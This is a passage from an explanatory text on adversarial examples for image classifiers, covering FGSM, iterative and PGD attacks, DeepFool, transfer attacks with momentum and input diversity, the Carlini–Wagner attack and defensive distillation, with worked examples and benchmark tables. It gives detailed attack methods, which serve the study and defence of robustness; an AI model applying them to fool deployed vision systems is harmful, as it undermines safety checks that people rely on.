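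*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same network and settings. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plus those for Pan's later method, which used the same protocol. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks.

| Training method | Main idea | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full step | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
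| FGSM with random start | Noise within the budget | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | Stronger noise, no clipping | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | Penalty on misaligned gradients | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | Removes label information | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| NuAT | Penalty on differences between clean and adversarial logits | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 |
| Pan's reset | Return to averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 63 |
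| PGD with averaged weights | Many steps | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. Scores with the random start vary widely, which suggests that some runs collapsed much earlier than others.

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. Their single-step networks use averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, these networks easily beat PGD training without averaged weights, which scores 44.3%, but at best tie with PGD training that uses them. The ranking also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT drops to 14.4%, while LIET reaches 26.6% and PGD with averaged weights 26.9%. Pan helped write the benchmark and develop both LIET and the reset, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

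A weak iterative attack is not enough to test the robustness of any of these networks. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD broke the network.

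## Repeated gradient steps and transfer between models

Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They usually fool the network whose gradients they use far more often than a single-step attack such as FGSM does. Iterative attacks initially fooled other networks less often than FGSM did, until researchers changed how they use the gradients.

### The basic iterative method

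Kurakin and colleagues call the repeated form of FGSM the basic iterative method (other papers call it I-FGSM). It starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and computes

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

The steps are:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_t$.
2. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
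3. Clip every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 0.1, a pixel whose original brightness is 0.95 may take any value from 0.85 to 1. Clipping is a form of projection, which means replacing an image outside the allowed region with the nearest one inside it. Under an L2 budget, the attacker projects by shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it gets longer than that.

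Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level out of 255 and took the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps. This gives 10 steps for $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\varepsilon = 16$. A pixel needs 16 steps in the same direction to reach the limit of 16, which leaves four extra steps. An attacker who needs only a wrong label can stop as soon as the label changes, while one who wants the classifier to be confident in the wrong label continues until the loss levels off.

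*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes a variant with step size $\alpha = \varepsilon / T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The steps can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker doesn't need to clip to the budget. The drawback is that a pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$ only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

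Recomputing the gradient also lets the attack change its mind about the direction of a pixel. Suppose two pixels may each change by up to 0.1, and that changes of $a$ and $b$ raise the loss by

$$3a + b - 40ab$$

The gradient at the original image is (3, 1), so FGSM brightens both pixels by 0.1 and gains $0.3 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0$. The iterative attack with $\alpha = 0.05$ does the following:

| Step | Change $(a, b)$ | Gradient there | Gain in loss |
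|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | (1, −1) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | (3, −3) | 0.30 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.05) | (5, −3) | 0.45 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.1) | (7, −3) | 0.60 |

Brightening the first pixel reverses the effect of the second, which shows up in the gradient after one step. At step 3, the attack clips the change to the first pixel, which would otherwise have been 0.15. The final gain of 0.6 is the largest possible within the budget.

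### Random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the name confusing, because it already referred to a general optimisation method and because the basic iterative method projects in the same way. The random start is the only difference. (The formula that Mądry and colleagues print has the gradient at $x$, but they mean the current image $x_t$.)

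A random start can lead to a worse result. In the two-pixel example, the change (−0.1, 0.1) is a local maximum with a gain of only 0.2. The gradient there is (−1, 5), which would push both pixels past their limits, so the attack cannot move from that point. If the steps are very small, about 28% of random starts end there, and the rest reach the gain of 0.6.

The remedy is to run the attack from several random starts and keep the best result. Three starts would all miss the better maximum only about 2% of the time. When researchers measure robust accuracy this way, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD images, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and steps of 0.01:

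| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Accuracy was still falling at the end of the table, so even 2,000 gradients per image give only an upper limit on this network's robust accuracy.

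### DeepFool

PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, while *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses repeated steps to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The attack, also called DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear, moves the image to where the boundary between two labels would then be, and repeats from the new image.

Take a classifier with two classes that gives an image a score $f(x)$ and decides by its sign. If $f$ is linear, the shortest way to the boundary is straight along the gradient, and the perturbation is

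$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2} \nabla f(x)$$

For a network this is only an estimate, so DeepFool recomputes the score and gradient after each step and continues until the label changes. This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero.

Suppose only one pixel may change, and changing it by $\delta$ gives a score of $0.2 - 2\delta + 4\delta^2$. The score is zero at the decision boundary, where $\delta \approx 0.1382$. DeepFool's steps bring $\delta$ to 0.1, 0.1333 and 0.1381, each closer to the boundary but still on the original side. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here gives 0.1409 and flips the label.

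With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and heads for the nearest. For class $k$ and the current label $y$, the estimate is the gap between their outputs divided by the length of the difference between their gradients:

$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\|_2}$$

In the earlier chicken picture, the logits were 2.2 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the gradient difference has length 4 for cat and 10 for dog, the estimated distances are 0.3 and 0.19. DeepFool steps toward "dog" because its distance is smaller, although "cat" has the higher logit. It recalculates the distances at every step, so the target can change.

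Under L∞, the length in the denominator becomes an L1 norm and every pixel changes by the same amount. The step then resembles FGSM's, but its size depends on the estimated distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, so its distances are upper bounds, like those of L-BFGS. DeepFool also needs the gradients of many class outputs at each step, whereas PGD needs the gradient of one loss.

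### Training against the strongest attack

Mądry and colleagues wanted to train networks that resist every attack within a budget, not just one. This means finding the weights that minimise the average, over the images, of the highest loss possible within the budget. Single-step training only approximates this min-max problem. The inner maximisation is the attacker's budget problem, and the outer minimisation is training. Problems of this form are much older than deep learning, and they trace them back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

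If the inner maximum of the loss for an image is below $\ln 2$, the network correctly classifies every version of that image within the budget. But PGD may not find the version with the highest loss, so a low loss under PGD doesn't prove that the maximum is below $\ln 2$.

Training also needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. The worst image changes as the weights change. Under Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, the program can still find the worst image, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient as in ordinary training, provided the functions are smooth. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks with ReLUs, which aren't smooth, or to maxima that PGD finds only approximately. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

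They also found that robust networks need to be larger. An MNIST network with very few filters learned to classify ordinary digits, but when they trained the same network on PGD images, it gave every image the same label. Correctly classifying every point within $\varepsilon$ of each image takes a more complicated boundary than classifying the images alone.

The CIFAR-10 network was trained against seven-step PGD, with a step size of 2 and a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. In 2017, robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 were a large advance. An MNIST network with the same architecture but no adversarial training fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM.

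### The first-order conjecture

Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss. That loss can have many local maxima, and there was no obvious reason to expect PGD to find a good one from a random start. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

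The final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the runs had not all reached the same maximum. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this gradient points towards the adversarial examples.

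They conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much higher maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought these would be too hard to find to matter in practice. They compared this to cryptography, which also protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

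All 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and loss, so their agreement shows that the starting point hardly matters, which is a narrower claim than the conjecture. If something about the network's gradients made PGD fail, it could make every run fail in the same way. Later gradient-only attacks qualified the conjecture. Some of those in AutoAttack use a different loss or an adaptive step size, and they fool networks on images where standard PGD fails.

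### Adversarial examples on other networks

An adversarial example transfers when it is made against one model but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by making adversarial images for each of their six MNIST models and running them on the other five. The table gives the error rates in per cent, with a row for each model attacked and a column for each model tested.

| Images made for | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 0.01 | Linear, decay 1 | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
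|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, decay 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Two layers of 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Two layers of 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

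Some of these errors are not due to transfer. The linear model with a decay of 1 misclassified 21.2% of the images before any attack, so the error rates of 21% to 25% in most of its column are close to its ordinary rate. The two networks with two hidden layers give clearer evidence of transfer, because they made no errors on clean images or on images with noise of 0.1. Images made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, and the reverse rate was 6.6%.

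The size of the change also affects how well an image transfers. The images that transferred best came from the linear model with a decay of 1, and fooling that model took the largest changes.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on each half to test whether transfer depends on shared training images. Between 5% and 8% of adversarial images transferred between networks trained on different halves, while noise of the same size caused error rates of 2% to 3%. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the transfer rate to between 22% and 50% but barely changed the error from noise. The L-BFGS attack minimises the change needed to cause a misclassification, so its images lie just past the decision boundary of the network it attacks. They fail against another network if its boundary is even slightly further away, which makes smallest-perturbation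 attacks a poor choice for transfer.

### Why networks make the same mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues saw transfer as further evidence for their linear explanation. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so their gradients point in similar directions. On this account, the direction of the perturbation is what matters, and a perturbed image fools any network whose loss rises far enough in that direction. If adversarial examples instead lay in tiny scattered pockets, there would be no reason for two networks to share them.

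If adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. Goodfellow et al. tested this by making FGSM images on a maxout network and giving them to softmax regression, which is linear, and to an RBF network, which is much less linear. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks. Picking one of the nine wrong labels at random would give a match about 11% of the time.

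Restricting the comparison to shared errors makes a large difference. Over all images that the maxout network misclassified, softmax regression gave the same label for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%, mainly because the RBF network was wrong less often. Goodfellow and colleagues say their hypothesis explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it. Similar-looking digits could also explain some of the agreement, since almost any classifier that gets a 4 wrong is likely to label it a 9. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues are another explanation, because two networks trained on similar data can learn to rely on the same faint patterns.

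### Why iterated examples transferred poorly

Kurakin and colleagues found that the more often an attack fooled its source, the network whose gradients it uses, the less well its images transferred to other networks. They made images on one Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and tested them on a second Inception v3, trained from a different random start, and on Inception v4. The transfer rate covers only the images that fooled the source, while the last two columns cover all the images.

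| Attack | Error on the source | Transfer rate to second v3 | Transfer rate to v4 | Error on second v3 | Error on v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% | 45% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% | 42% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% | 27% |

The attack that always fooled the source model rarely fooled other models. The second Inception v3 had a 32% error rate on its adversarial images, only about ten points higher than on clean images.

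The size of the gap between the basic iterative method and FGSM depends on how transfer is measured. The basic iterative method's transfer rate to the second Inception v3 is ten points lower, but the error over all images is almost the same. FGSM fools the source network on fewer images, probably the ones that are easiest to get wrong, and this raises its transfer rate. The basic iterative method still does worse on a stricter test, which counts an error only when the true label is not among the network's five most probable labels. On that test, its error on the second network was 17%, compared with 28% for FGSM.

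Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit, but they offered this only as a possible explanation and did not test it. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't apply to other images. An iterative attack may likewise exploit peculiarities of one set of weights.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) provides some evidence for it. In one experiment, the defence placed a 330×330 image inside a 331×331 frame, which allows only four positions. Images from iterative attacks transferred much less well between the four positions than images from single-step attacks. The network was the same each time and the image moved by at most one pixel in each direction, so the perturbations from iterative attacks must have depended on the exact alignment between the pixels and the network's weights.

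### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe FGSM as underfitting the source and the basic iterative method as overfitting it. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that is too crude, while the basic iterative method follows each new gradient greedily into a poor local maximum that other networks don't share. Their remedy is momentum, a common technique in training, which steers by a running total of the gradients instead of the latest one:

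$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. Setting $\mu$ to 0 gives the basic iterative method, and setting it to 1 gives every step equal weight. Dividing by the L1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

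Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient is 5, −2, 4 and −1 in four successive steps, in some small unit. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running total is 5, 3, 7 and 6, so the pixel moves up four times.

When images made with Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, adding momentum to the basic iterative method raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. FGSM reached 28.2%. The momentum attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. Wiyatno and colleagues report that as the number of steps grows, the transfer success rate falls for the basic iterative method but levels off with momentum.

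Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging their logits and computing the gradient of the resulting loss. An image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another network. Averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

Their team used eight networks and ten momentum steps to win the untargeted attack track of a 2017 competition whose entrants couldn't see the defences. According to Kurakin and colleagues' competition report, the winning attack fooled the defences 78% of the time on average, compared with 35% for FGSM, but only 14% of the time against the most resistant defence. The team also won the targeted track, with a 40% success rate, but its targeted images did not transfer at all. The team had attacked several widely used networks directly, and the images worked where defenders had built on the same networks.

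### Varying the input

If iterated perturbations depend on the exact alignment of pixels and weights, the attacker can prevent this by changing the alignment at every step. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built into the attack the random resizing and padding that several of them had earlier used as a defence. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack resizes the 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and pads it with black to 330×330. It computes the gradient through this transformation and applies the step to the original-sized image. To keep raising the loss, a perturbation therefore has to work at many positions and scales.

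They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that every network classified correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate the success rates. The images in this table come from attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 15:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
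| Basic iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| With varied input | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Momentum and varied input improve transfer by similar amounts, and combining them works much better than using either alone. Neither lowers the attack's success rate on the source model. In the last column, images made on a single ordinary network rarely fooled a network with ensemble adversarial training.

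Transfer also depends on how the source model was trained. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with images made by running seven steps of PGD on two other copies of it. Images from a copy with ordinary training left the network's accuracy at 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images, while images from another robust copy reduced it to 64.2%. FGSM images from the robust copy were slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 67.0%, so iterated examples don't always transfer worse than single-step ones.

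*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that varying the input stops helping once the source network is robust, and that resizing then accounts for most of the harm.

### Transfer attacks in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Most of the untargeted attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The test models were the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. The published averages include the source, which makes iterative attacks look better at transferring, so the last column here excludes it.

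| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Average of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and varied input | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

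The first four rows are in the same order as in the results of 2017 and 2018. MEF searches for flat maxima, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. Another network has a slightly different loss surface, and its loss is more likely to be high at a flat maximum than at a sharp one. OPS, which had the highest average, combines random perturbations with many transformations. Many of the recent attacks compute several gradients at each step, so the attacks in the table don't all use the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report this amount.

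The success rates count every misclassified image, including those a model gets wrong without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained model, which had an error of 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under the basic iterative method and 40.6% with momentum. These figures are similar even though the attacks are very different, which suggests that the model would get most of these images wrong without an attack. The error under OPS was 60.9%, so OPS probably does fool this model on many images.

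Attacking several networks at once still helps. When Wang and colleagues used all four convolutional networks as sources, the average success rate on the other nine models was 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone.

Targeted attacks have improved since the competition, but they transfer less well than untargeted ones. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step and took 300 steps in this test, had the best average. It produced the chosen label for 80.5% of images on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. OPS reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 13.0% on ViT.

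Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do no better than older ones, and they blame papers that compared their methods with weak alternatives. They recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, because some studies keep the unrounded pixel values, which an attacker who has to submit a file could not do.

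## The choice of loss function and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Random starts and momentum change how an attack increases the loss, but the attacker also chooses which loss to use. The attacker's goal is to change the label, and cross-entropy is only one smooth substitute for that goal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven substitutes and used the best one in their attack. The attack found smaller perturbations than earlier methods and defeated a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

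### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner start from the smallest-perturbation problem with a target label $t$ and replace the condition on the label with a penalty, $c f(x+\delta)$. They want $f$ to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label. The table shows how seven candidates performed on 1,000 MNIST images. In the formulas, $(u)^+$ means the larger of $u$ and 0, and $\text{softplus}(u) = \ln(1+e^u)$ is a smooth version of it.

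| Objective | Success, easiest target | L2 size | Success, random target | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy for the target, shifted by a constant | 100% | 2.46 | 100% | 4.35 |
| 2. $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 80% | 4.55 | 44% | 3.22 |
| 3. $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \ln 2$ | 77% | 4.54 | 44% | 3.47 |
| 4. $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 86% | 5.01 | 55% | 4.03 |
| 5. Minus the logarithm of twice the target's probability | 100% | 1.97 | 100% | 3.58 |
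| 6. $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 100% | 1.94 | 100% | 3.47 |
| 7. $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \ln 2$ | 100% | 1.96 | 100% | 3.53 |

The L2 sizes are averages over successful attacks only. Objective 2 has the lowest average for random targets because it failed on more than half of the images, presumably the harder ones.

Objective 6, the logit margin, did best. For the earlier chicken picture with "dog" as the target, it is 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9. It falls to 0 when the dog logit equals the highest of the others, and stays at 0 if the dog logit exceeds it. Only the distance term then matters, so the attack shrinks the perturbation instead of raising the dog logit further above the others.

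Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives. They name cross-entropy as the worst, which doesn't match their results. Cross-entropy never failed, and its perturbations were only about a quarter larger than those of the logit margin. The failures came from objectives 2 to 4, which use probabilities directly.

The results for objectives 1 and 5 are hard to interpret because the printed formulas contain errors. Minimising objective 1 as printed would push the image away from the target, and objective 5 takes the logarithm of a negative number. If the table describes the two objectives correctly, they differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient, which means something else must explain why objective 5 did better.

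### Why the penalty weight can fail

The weight $c$ stays fixed while the attack modifies the image. This works well if the slope of $f$ stays roughly the same during the attack, and badly if it changes a lot.

Take a network with two classes and an image in which only one black pixel may change. Let the target's logit start 15 below the other one and overtake it when the pixel has brightened by 0.3, so that the gap is $50(\delta - 0.3)$. The table gives the steepness of four objectives, ignoring signs:

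| Objective | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.15$ | Just before 0.3 | $\delta = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 0.000015 | 0.028 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy for the true label | 0.000015 | 0.028 | 25 | 50 |
| Cross-entropy for the target | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Logit margin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The distance term $\delta^2$ pulls the pixel back with a slope of $2\delta$. With the logit margin, any $c$ above 0.012 overcomes this pull all the way to the boundary. With the first objective, $c$ has to be about 960 to move the pixel away from its starting point. With $c$ that large, the penalty near the boundary is about 20,000 times as steep as the distance term. In an image with many pixels, the attack would move in whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, regardless of how large the perturbation gets.

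Carlini and Wagner observed this on real networks. The average slope was about one millionth near the original image and 0.5 at the closest adversarial example, and objective 4 needed an average $c$ of a million. To check why, they measured the target's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this linear rise into an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep in the middle.

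Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy. It holds for the cross-entropy of the true label, which untargeted attacks such as FGSM and PGD usually maximise. The cross-entropy of the target label, however, is steep at the original image and flattens only after the label has changed. Its weakness is that it keeps decreasing as the image is changed further just past the decision boundary, where the logit margin loss has already stopped decreasing.

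### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

An attack must also produce a valid image. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing the box constraint.

**Projected gradient descent** clips every pixel to the allowed range after each step. This can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because their running totals don't account for the change clipping makes to the image.

**Clipped gradient descent** lets the variables go out of range and clips them only inside $f$. If a variable reaches 1.4, the network receives 1, and small changes to the variable don't affect $f$. The derivative is then zero, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring the pixel back into range.

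**A change of variables** removes the constraint. The attack searches over a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. Values of 0, 1 and 3 for $w_i$ give brightnesses of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.998. Pure black and pure white would need infinite values of $w_i$, so in practice the attack stretches the range slightly.

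The method used to keep pixel values in the valid range matters much less than the choice of objective. With the logit margin and random targets, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with clipping. Although projection did slightly better, the change of variables works with any optimiser.

### The L2 attack step by step

With these choices, the attack solves

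$$\min_w \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \right\|_2^2 + c\, f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

where $f$ is the logit margin. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target label and a value of $c$, and set $w$ so that it gives the original image or a random image nearby.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to $w$, and update $w$ with the optimiser Adam. Repeat for up to 10,000 steps.
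3. Look for the smallest working $c$ with 20 rounds of binary search, as in the L-BFGS attack.
4. Repeat from other random starting points, no further from the original than the closest adversarial image so far, and keep the best result.
5. Round every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels and check the label again.

Adam uses running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient to give each variable its own step size. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. A full search of 20 rounds of 10,000 steps takes 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Most of that is a safety margin, because 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps.

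Rounding matters because the attack's changes are so small. If a pixel starts at a whole brightness level, rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, so the image may no longer receive the target label. If that happens, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the target label returns. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed. Earlier work mostly ignored rounding. This was reasonable because rounding rarely affects an FGSM perturbation of 0.1.

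The attack can also aim for a confident mistake. For this it uses

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit should exceed the runner-up's. A tie is enough when $\kappa = 0$, but with $\kappa = 5$ the function keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which makes the target $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the runner-up.

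Adversarial examples that are misclassified with higher confidence transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial images that also fooled the second network rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. A larger $\kappa$ moves the images further past the decision boundary but requires a larger perturbation.

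### Comparison with DeepFool

DeepFool was the strongest earlier L2 attack in the comparison. It aims for any wrong label, so its figures belong beside those for the easiest target. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these average L2 sizes:

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
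| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

For ImageNet, the last column uses the least likely label. The MNIST figures don't match the table comparing objectives because they come from a different experiment.

DeepFool's perturbations were between 1.6 and 5 times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations for the easiest target. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached even the hardest target with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong label. DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and these results show that the bounds can be loose.

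A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.32 is tiny for an ImageNet picture. If colour values can change only by whole brightness levels, it can alter at most about 6,700 of the 268,203 values, or 2.5%.

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 attack is 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although it takes at most a few minutes per image. This is fast enough for attacking or testing a finished network, but far too slow for generating new adversarial images at every step of training.

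### The L∞ attack

Gradient descent works poorly if the attack is adapted to L∞ by replacing the L2 term with $\|\delta\|_\infty$, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm penalises the first and has a derivative of zero for the second. The next step shrinks the first change and may let the second grow to 0.50, after which only the second is penalised. The search can go back and forth like this without making progress.

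Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \left(|\delta_i| - \tau\right)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.4$, both pixels in the example get the same pull towards zero. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with all changes below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below $\tau$. Reaching 0.16, the average for MNIST with random targets, takes about 17 reductions.

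Under L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack improved less on earlier attacks than it did under L2. With random targets, its changes had an average L∞ size of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, compared with 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01 for iterated FGSM. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM found smaller changes (0.0078 versus 0.0092), despite the paper's statement that its attacks are never worse. Iterated FGSM is also about ten times faster, so it remains a reasonable choice for this norm.

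### Defensive distillation

The logit margin made the greatest difference against defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and others had proposed. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. The defence keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j / T}}$$

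A high temperature evens out the probabilities. At $T = 100$, the chicken picture's logits of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network with the softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
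4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

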